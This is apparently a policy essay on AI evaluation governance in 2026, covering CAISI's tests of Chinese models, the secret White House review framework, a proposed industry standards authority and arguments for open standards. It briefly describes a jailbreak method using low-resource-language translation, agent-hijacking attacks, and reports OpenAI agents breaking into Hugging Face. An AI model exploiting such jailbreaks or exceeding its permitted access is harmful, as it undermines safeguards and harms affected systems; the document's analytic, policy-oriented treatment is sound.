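China, whose models come closest to the American ones, isn't among the ten members of the Network that UK AISI lists. Even if the Network agreed on a protocol for every kind of test, the agreement could still leave China out. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) considered three groups that could work on standards together: the countries that signed a declaration on AI safety in Seoul, the United States and China with some of those countries, or the whole world. Governments chose something close to the first. The United States and China have since moved further apart, to judge from Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

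### What China tests

Chinese and Western researchers mostly agree about which extreme risks to look for. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a risk framework for frontier models. The laboratory then tested Chinese and American models for cyberattack skills, biological and chemical knowledge, manipulation, autonomous AI research, deception, self-replication and collusion between agents. It reported that no model had crossed the framework's "red lines". Much of this list overlaps with UK AISI's work. CAISI's published tests of Chinese models are narrower, covering general ability, cyber skills, safeguards and political censorship, but not deception or self-replication.

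China's compulsory tests have a different purpose. Companies must assess their chatbots before offering them to the Chinese public, and a 2024 document from the national cybersecurity standards committee explains how. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, which range from discrimination to content that violates "core socialist values". It must ask the model at least 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model also has to refuse at least 95% of the questions it shouldn't answer and no more than 5% of those it should. A national standard with similar requirements took effect in November 2025. Neither the Network's guidance nor the EU's Code of Practice is this exact about question counts or pass marks.

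CAISI also tests political content. It asks a model questions on sensitive subjects and counts how many of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points the answers agree with. In its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the model's answers agreed with an average of about 26% of the talking points when it was tested in Chinese and 7% in English. A model that contradicts the party's position does better on CAISI's test and may fail the Chinese one. A better protocol can't fix this, because the governments disagree about the right answers. But they could leave political content out of a shared standard and still cover exploit skill, biology and most of science.

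### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

To combine results from several benchmarks, CAISI borrows item response theory from school examinations. It gives each model *i* an ability θ and each task *j* a difficulty δ, then finds the values that best fit the results:

probability that model *i* solves task *j* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI rates models' ability on a scale where every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. In May, CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a rating of 800, compared with 999 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,260 for GPT-5.5, each with a margin of 27 or 28 points. On a task that DeepSeek V4 would solve half the time, Opus 4.6 would therefore succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. The estimate that DeepSeek V4 was eight months behind comes from comparing its rating with those of earlier American models.

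DeepSeek's own figures put the model level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. The difference comes largely from the choice of benchmarks:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 74% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 32%, estimated from some of the tasks | 46% |
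| PortBench (software, not public) | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, semi-private) | 46% | 63% |

The last three didn't appear in DeepSeek's report. Contamination may have raised the model's scores on the older public tests, but it probably isn't the whole explanation, since CTF-Archive is also public. DeepSeek V4 may be weaker at cyber tasks and unfamiliar puzzles than at mathematics, where it beat Opus 4.6 on all three of CAISI's tests. The eight-month figure weights five subjects equally, and someone who wanted a model for mathematics would reasonably weight them differently.

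The gap in cyber skills is clearer. In July, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 ran its own code on the target in none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. In The Last Ones, the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best models did so six and seven times.

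Critics have good reasons to question the neutrality of CAISI's evaluations. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented it as proof that American AI dominated and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Eric Hartford, who develops open models, called the evaluation a political attack and stressed that it had found no backdoors or spyware. Later reports also include material with little bearing on safety. The Kimi K2 Thinking report compares the model's downloads with those of other models, and the GLM-5.2 report gives the developer's market value.

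The safeguard comparison has a more technical weakness. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the American models ran with the protections the public gets, including filters outside the model. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without whatever filters Z.ai adds to its online service. This is the right test for someone worried about criminals downloading the model, but it can't show that Z.ai's product has weaker protections than OpenAI's.

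The capability scores are easier to defend. CAISI chose its full set of benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 before seeing the results. For GLM-5.2, it reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two public benchmarks and used Z.ai's recommended prompt for mathematics; the scores would have been 5–10% lower without it. CAISI also published findings favorable to GLM-5.2, including that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and that none of 31 public attacks hijacked it when it was working as an agent.

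The numbers are credible, even if politicians use them selectively. PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, is the main part outsiders can't check. Britain's involvement in the Kimi K3 test helps a little, but Britain is a close US ally, and the two institutes published joint results rather than separate ones that readers could compare. It would be more convincing if Singapore's institute ran PortBench on the same Chinese and American models.

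### Languages and local harms

Kimi K2 Thinking answered the same questions differently in Chinese and English, which shows that test results in one language may not hold in another. Safeguards can also vary by language. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. By trying each request in several of these languages, they got GPT-4 to comply with 79% of them, compared with less than 1% in English. GPT-4 is long out of date, and the Network's joint exercises found much smaller differences in newer models, some of them too small to distinguish from chance.

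Translating a test doesn't help if the test leaves out the harm that matters locally. In *The Geopolitics of AI Benchmarks*, Deshmukh (2026) makes this argument using the example of India, where studies have found that models repeat stereotypes about caste and religion that Western fairness tests hardly cover. In 2025, MIT Technology Review asked GPT-5 to complete 105 sentences from an Indian test by choosing between two castes. GPT-5 picked the stereotyped answer in 76% of them. A developer whose model did well on an American test of racial and gender bias might never find this out.

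Deshmukh wants "evaluation sovereignty", where a country's own institutions can design and check benchmarks for its languages, laws and risks. Her case is strong for tests of discrimination but weaker for the cybersecurity agency's exploit test, because a flaw in a web browser is the same in Delhi as in London. Results would also be harder to compare if every country wrote its own version of every test. A shared standard could instead fix how to sample items, train markers and calculate uncertainty, while each country supplied its own items on discrimination. Scores wouldn't be comparable between countries, but models would be comparable within each one, which is what an Indian regulator needs.

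The Network's joint exercises were a partial solution, since institutes translated the tasks and marked the answers in their own languages. But India isn't a member, and Kenya is the only African member.

### Who can afford to test

The fees for running a model seldom stop a government from testing it. UK AISI and CAISI allow up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at The Last Ones, so ten attempts can use a billion. At the prices CAISI lists for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a billion tokens would cost at most $3,480, even if the model wrote all of them. The actual cost would probably be much lower, because an agent mostly rereads earlier text, for which DeepSeek charges less than two cents per million tokens. Leading American models cost more, and a broad set of tests needs many runs, but a small institute could still afford a few.

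A government that wanted to run its own tests would struggle to find the people. Tests on a simulated network need experts to build the network and someone to read the transcripts and work out why a run failed. Tests for weapons risks need even rarer skills. OpenAI's plan for American AI law lists classified intelligence, expertise in defence against biological and chemical weapons, and secure computing among the federal government's resources that no company can replicate, and most other governments can't replicate them either.

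Access to models is the hardest part of testing to obtain. UK AISI and CAISI ran their capability tests on American models with the outer safeguards switched off, which requires the developer's cooperation. The US government can also restrict access. In June 2026, a Commerce Department order limiting foreign access forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for a time (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A foreign institute in the middle of an evaluation could do nothing about such an order. In contrast, anyone with enough hardware can download and run the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which CAISI tested on rented servers with some of Nvidia's most powerful chips. A country outside the small group with special access may therefore find it easier to examine Chinese frontier models than American ones.

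The French institute advises starting from the decision a test will inform, which gives a small country a good reason not to repeat the exploit test. If UK AISI has already shown that a model can break into company networks, another score probably won't change the advice to patch faster. The same money could pay for a test of whether the model gives safe medical advice in the national language, which no foreign institute is likely to run. According to UK AISI's summary, the French institute also wants evaluators to state a test's limits, which would help countries that have to use someone else's score.

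But a government can rely on other countries' test results only if those results are good. In *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, Lee Tiedrich cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that tests often fail to predict how AI performs in real use. A government that relies on another country's score takes on this weakness too, and may not have the staff to notice it. Reusing one test in several markets would save companies money, but it wouldn't give Kenya or Sierra Leone their own laboratories.

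Some richer governments have offered to share their expertise, but funding is very uneven between countries. Under the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two countries will exchange information about evaluation practice and explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests. Britain has since offered UK AISI's expertise to other countries. At the Network's first meeting in 2024, delegates pledged $11 million for research on deepfakes and fraud, according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). Britain's latest budget alone allocated £500 million to a package that includes frontier testing, although much of that will go to cyber defences and to protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

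### Different reasons for testing

Even well-funded governments can want different tests, as CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show. The model refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but on ten ExploitBench tasks it never refused to help develop an attack. A security agency would worry about the ExploitBench result and want harder exploit tasks. A consumer regulator might care more that public attacks failed to hijack the model while it handled emails and documents, and would want to know how often it misleads customers or treats them unfairly. A trade ministry would mainly want a test that other countries accept, so that its companies don't have to pay for a separate one in each market.

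A country's reasons for testing AI affect who sees the results. A consumer regulator can publish almost everything, while a security agency has to hide its most revealing test tasks and may share them only with allies. OpenAI's *Keeping America out in front on AI* calls for safety institutes to cooperate so that "democracies and like-minded nations" can share evaluations. That would make it easier to share sensitive material, but it would exclude China, which makes most of the leading open-weight models.

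The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, criticises OpenAI's plan for American AI law on similar grounds. It argues that by starting from recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that develops its own successors, OpenAI moves policy away from consumer protection and competition and towards national security, making the large developers the state's partners rather than companies it regulates. It also points out that the plan would set up institutions to track recursive self-improvement, although nobody has agreed on how to measure it. This second objection is stronger, because self-improving AI could be a real security problem even though OpenAI has an obvious interest in being a partner.

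### The proposals of autumn 2026

In September, OpenAI's autonomous systems had recently broken into Hugging Face, and political leaders began to talk about common tests much more urgently. Their statements commit almost nobody to measuring anything in particular:

| Proposal | Backers | What they would measure |
|---|---|---|
| *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 21 September | 21 countries and the European Commission | Calls for compulsory testing before release, but names no tests |
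| OpenAI's proposal, 21 September | OpenAI | Suggests measuring progress towards self-improving AI, with no agreed method |
| Paris Declaration, 9 November | Nine countries and nine companies | Promises a common evaluation framework and standardised results, but names no tests |
| Manchester Compact, planned for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 | Britain | Sets out four principles, with details of standards to follow |

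The September statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), asks companies to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess risks. It also asks UN members to explore an institution that could bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. Somebody would still have to define the threshold and the test for it, because the statement defines neither. The first version listed 20 countries, and *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 a day later. The United States and China were both missing, according to *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (The Hague Insider, 2026). Only five of the Network's ten members were on the first list, so even governments that already test models together hadn't all signed.

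OpenAI wants the United States to lead on global AI standards. It published *Building standards for the next phase of AI* on the same day as the leaders' statement. Earlier that month, Lehane (2026) had called on governments to develop common ways to measure AI's contribution to AI research, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* that the standards would run through CAISI and national industry bodies, building on institutes in ten other countries, including India but not China. They would cover how much research AI does by itself inside a company, when people must review that research, and how to classify incidents. OpenAI says the standards wouldn't be licences, and each government would decide whether to put them into law.

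Even allies would have difficulty measuring autonomous research. Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from METR's October assessment of it, and companies would probably be even less willing to show such evidence to a foreign government.

*OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, urged rival laboratories to adopt a simpler measure, the text-prediction score called perplexity, as a common benchmark of capability. Perplexity takes little compute to measure and doesn't saturate as quickly as an exam. But the laboratories would need to agree on a language, a shared text that none of them had trained on, and a unit other than tokens, because models divide text differently. A government also couldn't use a perplexity score to determine whether a model will help someone build a weapon, so the score could complement the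 exploit test but not replace it.

Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) goes furthest on measurement. Its signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. Britain, France, Japan and Canada signed, as did Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Google, Meta and the Chinese developers did not. The declaration doesn't specify the format, and developers promise to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate" and in line with existing arrangements. A database like *Every Eval Ever* could supply the format quickly. If the format requires the token limit and the scoring rule, the declaration will have done more to make results comparable than the other proposals.

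*Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the four principles of the Manchester Compact: people keep control of AI, developers are open about risks, independent experts can check their work, and AI serves the public. UK AISI will publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (UK AISI, October 2026) says the institute isn't trying to impose requirements on developers, so these standards will probably be voluntary at first.

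The G20 has an advantage over the Paris group because both the United States and China belong to it. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain needs the support of both. The two countries may find it easier to agree on a measurement than on who should control AI. CAISI has already reproduced Chinese developers' scores on public benchmarks. An American and a Chinese institute could therefore each state a tolerance, run the same open-weight model on the same public test and publish the score on every item, without having to reveal any secrets.

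## Evaluation rules written in private: two American cases from 2026

Some of the most important rules for testing frontier models in the United States are hard for outsiders to check. In the summer of 2026, the White House finished a procedure for reviewing new models before release and showed it only to companies it had invited. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had all commented on a draft, were meanwhile discussing a standards body of their own.

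### What the executive order classifies

In April, Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos had powerful hacking abilities, and Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traces the government's response to that announcement. President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a cyber benchmark and a framework for working with AI developers, and it treats the secrecy of the two differently:

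| Part of the scheme | What the order says about secrecy | What the government has published |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking process for cyber capabilities | Classified | Nothing |
| Threshold for a "covered frontier model" | The classified process determines it | Nothing |
| Voluntary framework for developers | Not marked as classified, with no duty to publish | A general description in the order |
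| Choice of "trusted partners" who get early access | Nothing | No names or criteria |

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic intelligence, consults other officials and then decides which models are covered. The Commerce Department has a consulting role through the director of NIST, and the order doesn't mention CAISI. Agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

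Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* describes the threshold as classified too. The order doesn't say that the threshold itself must stay secret, though Axios' reading is natural because a classified process produces the threshold. Hiding the test tasks makes sense, but there is less reason to hide the threshold, because an attacker would learn very little from a pass mark.

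Outsiders also can't judge how reliable the designation is. Suppose, for illustration, that the benchmark had 100 independent tasks and a threshold of 50%. A model with a true success rate of 45% would still reach the threshold about 18% of the time by luck. A larger token budget could also raise the same model's score to the threshold. The NSA may have dealt with both problems, but a researcher can't check without knowing the number of tasks and the test conditions.

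The framework lets developers ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose the trusted partners. Under the order, the government's access can last up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to other trusted partners. Press accounts often incorrectly describe it as up to 30 days before public release. If the government took the full 30 days and the partners then had the model for two weeks before the public, the public would get it about six weeks after the government did.

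### How voluntary the framework is

The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. As Just Security points out, the administration couldn't lawfully have created such a system without authority from an existing or new statute. But the clause limits only that section, and the government has other powers over AI companies.

Ten days later, the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, according to *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit by the American nonprofit Protect Democracy. The government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. It first restored access for some trusted partners, whom it did not name, and lifted the controls on 30 June. OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6,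 but at the government's request it released the model as a limited preview on 26 June.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only and that the government now runs a de facto licensing system. Both episodes happened before the agencies had finished the framework, so they show what can happen to a company outside it, not how it works. Any developer deciding whether to volunteer a model will remember them.

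### What companies saw of it

The White House said on 3 August that it had met its 1 August deadline. The next day it went over the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Developers had sent back marked-up copies of an earlier draft, but at the meeting they couldn't scan or photograph the final text, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). Participants have essentially relied on memory since then. This is a poor way to pass on a testing procedure, because two companies that remember a condition differently could both believe they are complying.

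Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* says that a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". One source told Axios that the government in effect expects companies to know when they are making a frontier model.

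This reported definition also fits badly with the order, which bases the designation on cyber capabilities alone. A model that could help design a biological weapon would surely pose a national security risk, but it might score poorly on a cyber benchmark. We can't tell from the public accounts whether such a model would be covered.

The framework excludes open models and explicitly says that it doesn't restrict them once they are released. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that smaller and open-source labs worry customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Companies that work with open weights don't know whether they could submit a model if they wanted to. The exclusion may also help them, since they face fewer hurdles while they catch up.

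Nolan also notes that the exclusion covers the Chinese models that worry Washington most. This gap is smaller than it sounds, because DeepSeek or Moonshot AI would probably not volunteer a model to the NSA, and CAISI can download and test their open models after release. Still, the exclusion means the government reviews American closed models in secret while publishing its evaluations of Chinese open ones.

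During a review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment with detailed access logs. The framework would also limit access by "employees". Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff might have to stop or reduce their use of the model, which would be a significant restriction. But officials encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for launch, so the limit would do little to restrict earlier internal use. Several agencies would share the review, so companies may also have trouble finding out who is responsible for a decision.

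The final text has no process for publicly reporting incidents that a model causes before release. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face weeks earlier. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page account of the attack, and the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis of about 1,300 agent transcripts. Protect Democracy argues in its complaint that these researchers can't tell whether the federal review tests for the same failure, so they may duplicate its work or contradict it.

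### The government's reasons and its critics

The administration has said little about why it won't publish a document that isn't classified. A White House official told Axios in August, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them". The official implied that the government may withhold the document but gave no reason for doing so. TechRadar reported that the White House has also argued there are legitimate grounds for withholding some aspects of the evaluation. Fortune (2026) couldn't establish whether the secrecy was for national security or because officials didn't want advice from outside experts. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called the secrecy "baffling".

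The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that officials should withhold details that would help someone carry out a cyberattack, but it wants the definitions and evaluation criteria to be public. Otherwise, it argues, people may suspect favouritism when the government clears a model and a political grudge when it blocks one. Cato also asks whether a company would still be liable for harm if its safety claims were false but the government had approved the model.

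A secret review could still find a serious danger in time for the developer to fix it, so Cato goes too far when it suggests that a framework this opaque is worse than none. Cato assumes that a review is mainly meant to reassure the public. Its objection is much stronger against using the review as evidence that a model is safe. As Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute argues, the public can't judge the quality or relevance of the benchmarks, or see which organisations shaped the framework.

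Opposition has come from across the political spectrum. On 9 September, 28 groups, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen, signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). They accept some secrecy but want to see the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They warn that sharing these only with the largest companies could lead to regulatory capture, where an industry gains control of its regulator. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI, wants a civilian agency in charge.

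Protect Democracy's lawsuit is narrower than the criticism around it. On 7 August the group asked four agencies for records, and it sued on 1 September, when they hadn't produced any. It is seeking the framework's text, the terms of participation, the names of participants and the rules for granting access, but not the classified benchmarks or thresholds. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) shows that the group also asked for a preliminary injunction, because companies release new models so often that the records could be out of date before an ordinary case ended.

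The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was also unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders still didn't know, including whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. It's less clear whether the government has used the framework. Protect Democracy alleges that officials apply it to each new release, but only "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes without direct knowledge. In early September, a White House official said implementation was continuing, and sources told Axios that companies still didn't know how to begin a review.

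### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Two weeks before the White House completed its framework, a more public form of oversight seemed possible. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, had proposed an American-led standards body that would vet frontier models before release and slow the industry down if necessary. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. Within a week, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the administration was considering an independent regulator with industry input.

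On 15 September 2026, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* that OpenAI had confirmed it was working with the other two companies to create one. According to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, the discussions began before Dario Amodei publicly called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing.

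The other details come from unnamed sources. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in late September that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order didn't win enough support inside the administration.

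The Authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. It would also turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. For example, a promise to "test for dangerous cyber capabilities" could become a requirement to run particular tasks with a stated token budget. A standard that detailed would make results easier to compare than the Network's eight areas of consensus do, at least among the companies that followed it.

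### What FINRA has that the Authority would lack

FINRA is private, but it operates under a public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It must file proposed rules with the SEC, which publishes them for public comment. Most significant changes then need the SEC's approval. Some routine ones take effect when filed, but the SEC can suspend them within 60 days. The SEC also inspects FINRA, can amend its rules, and hears appeals from firms that FINRA has punished. Those firms can then appeal to a federal court.

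Stock exchanges follow the same filing procedure, and the Long-Term Stock Exchange is now using it for AI. Its proposed rules would require annual independent examinations of companies' AI risk policies and safeguards, along with public reporting, according to the exchange's announcement in Traders Magazine (*Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC*, 1 December 2026). Critics can read the proposal and send the SEC their objections before it decides.

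Without this part of the FINRA model, nobody outside the Authority would have a right to see a draft, and no public official could reject one. The choice of how to count cheating, for example, changed METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol more than twentyfold. Under a FINRA-style procedure, METR could argue publicly for one rule and the agency would have to consider its comment, but without that procedure the Authority could choose a rule and announce it.

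Brokerages that deal with the American public also generally have to join FINRA, so they can't leave when they dislike a rule. An AI company could ignore the Authority, whose enforcement powers remain undefined. Meta might do so, since Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

FINRA's powers come from a statute, so the draft executive order probably couldn't have created a true equivalent even if it had succeeded. The Authority would need an act of Congress to get the same powers. Public supervision doesn't guarantee good work. Both FINRA and the SEC examined Bernard Madoff's firm for years without finding his fraud.

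### The case for going ahead, and the charge of self-interest

The companies have a reasonable case for starting without the government. They tried to involve it, and waiting could leave dangerous gaps. Congress has passed no law on how to report AI incidents, the industry has no formal process, and the White House framework has no public one. A deadline from the Authority for reporting the next Hugging Face attack would be an improvement even if only three companies followed it. The companies also have the models and staff to write detailed tests quickly. But they could draft in public without a federal partner, since publishing each proposal and answering comments requires no new law.

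Stan reports that Bill Gates called self-regulation insufficient for AI, and that Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised it. The founders could write lenient rules that make their own models look better or safer. If every model had to run in its developer's preferred scaffold, for instance, Astra's higher ARC-AGI-3 score would become the official one. Very demanding rules could also favour the founders, because Google can afford months of testing more easily than a start-up can.

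The power to certify auditors is probably the most worrying. If the Authority set the qualifications, the companies under examination would help decide who could examine them. They could exclude a critical evaluator with a rule that looks neutral, such as a minimum number of staff or years of experience. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions for embedded evaluators rule out governance by a frontier company. It would be better for an independent panel to certify auditors.

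A closed group of competitors also faces antitrust risk, which public supervision can reduce. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the US Supreme Court allowed an antitrust claim against the exchange for making its members cut their direct phone lines to two outside firms without a hearing. The SEC had no power to review the exchange's decision. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the court protected the exchange's fixed commissions from antitrust challenge because the SEC had authority over them and actively used it. An AI standards body that no agency supervises looks more like the exchange in *Silver*, especially if it excludes an auditor or a rival without a fair hearing.

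A 2004 American law limits the damages that standards bodies face, but only if they notify the government and their procedures are open, balance different interests and allow appeals. It doesn't cover the companies that take part in setting the standards.

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, the Associated Press reported. They allege that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman had said that safety work needn't wait for one. A shared test would be easier to defend than an agreed slowdown if each company remained free to decide when to release its models. But Hassabis's original proposal included the power to slow the industry, and an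 Authority's use of that power would be close to the conduct the subscribers allege.

The companies' target date for launching the Authority had not yet passed in early December 2026. In late September the Authority was still a plan, with a provisional name and no confirmed chief executive. The companies had reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, who was a White House adviser on AI until June. The working group was debating whether the Authority should test models itself, as CAISI does now. An Authority controlled by its founders would not be a third-party evaluator of their models, however good its tests were.

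## The case for building consensus openly, and the objections

Critics of the White House framework and the planned Standards Authority want both to be more open, which could mean several things. The cybersecurity agency that tests models for exploit skill could open or close five parts of its work separately:

| What can be open or closed | In the exploit test |
|---|---|
| Who decides | The people who write and approve the rules, their employers and their funders |
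| The criteria | What counts as exploit skill, and the score at which the agency will act |
| The methods | The tools, token budget, number of attempts, scoring rule and statistics |
| The test items | The vulnerable programs and the working attacks on them |
| The results | Each model's scores, and any runs the agency left out |

People often argue about different rows without noticing. An official who warns that publication would help attackers is usually thinking of the test items, while a critic who asks what a "covered frontier model" is wants the criteria. The Cato Institute makes a single complaint that the White House has hidden the criteria, the evaluators, the participating companies and the results, although a government might have a good reason to hide one of these and not the others. In the FrontierMath dispute, people objected that they hadn't known who was paying and who could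 see the questions. Few objected to the questions being private. On Chatbot Arena, the hidden information was the results of the variants that companies chose not to release.

### The argument for openness

The case for settling evaluation rules in the open has five premises:

1. Outsiders can repeat only what somebody has described to them.
2. Outside scrutiny finds errors.
3. Interested parties choose tests that favour them.
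4. People judged by a rule need to know what it is.
5. Other organisations are more likely to adopt a standard if they helped to make it or can inspect it.

The first point is nearly a truism, but it doesn't show that protocols must be published, because two institutes could exchange them privately and repeat each other's tests. Publication matters when readers have reason to think that both institutes share interests or would make the same mistakes.

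Outside reviewers do find errors in benchmarks, as FutureHouse did in Humanity's Last Exam, though insiders can find them too, as Epoch AI did in FrontierMath. The chance of finding an error depends on how many people look. If each reviewer independently has a 5% chance of spotting a flaw, ten reviewers will find it about 40% of the time and fifty about 92%. Reviewers with the same training aren't independent, so the real figures would be lower. Many published benchmarks may get no careful reviewers, which is a reason to publish the methods and also give people an incentive to check them, such as a prize.

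Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, make the fullest case about interested parties. In most industries, they argue, people first agree on a standard and evaluators then check products against it. In AI, evaluations came first and are now used in place of standards. Companies and officials describe these evaluations in the language of standards, so a test written by one company can seem as authoritative as a standard that many parties negotiated. New benchmarks keep appearing, and nobody has settled which ones suit which purpose, so a company can pick the tests it does well on.

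Most of the benchmarks that developers highlighted in 2025 appeared in only one developer's announcements, which fits this account. But Abdu and Jacobs rely mainly on public statements, which are better evidence of how people talk about evaluations than of whether anyone was misled. Dario Amodei said in Senate testimony that the science of testing AI was in its infancy, and Abdu and Jacobs treat this as an argument for delaying regulation. His testimony may have had that effect, but he was right about the science. More than a year later, government institutes were still finding that differences in their scores came from their own software.

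Governments, evaluators and academics, like companies, have something to gain from particular rules and tests, so it would be hard to find enough experts with no stake in the result. It's easier to publish who decides, who pays them and which tests they considered and dropped.

The premise about knowing the rule applies to the criteria rather than the test items, much as a student needs the syllabus but not the exam paper. By itself, it justifies telling only the companies under review, which is roughly what the White House did. However, a start-up that might build a covered model next year also needs to know the criteria, and so do businesses that rely on the verdict. The Cato Institute argues that a business whose AI product fails should be able to tell whether its own setup was to blame or whether nobody could have foreseen the problem. It can't do that without knowing what the evaluators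 checked.

The premise about adoption is the hardest to test within AI, because few evaluation standards are old enough. Cryptography has a longer record, and much of it involves NIST.

### Three cases from cryptography

In October 2000, NIST chose an algorithm by two Belgian cryptographers as the new national encryption standard, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). *NIST selects algorithm for a new Advanced Encryption Standard* (Jackson, 2000) describes a three-year contest with 15 entries from around the world and two rounds of attacks by outside experts. The rules required a publicly disclosed algorithm (Cryptographic competitions, *AES*), so rivals, who had an incentive to find flaws in each other's designs, could look for them. NIST cut the field to five finalists, invited more analysis, and explained its choice in the *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard*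 (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2001).

The AES process was open because everyone could see the candidates, the attacks and the reasons, though NIST made the final decision itself. The standard has lasted. In July 2026, Anthropic announced an improved attack on AES, but it works on only seven of the ten rounds of scrambling in the 128-bit version and needs an impractical amount of data, according to The Hacker News (2026).

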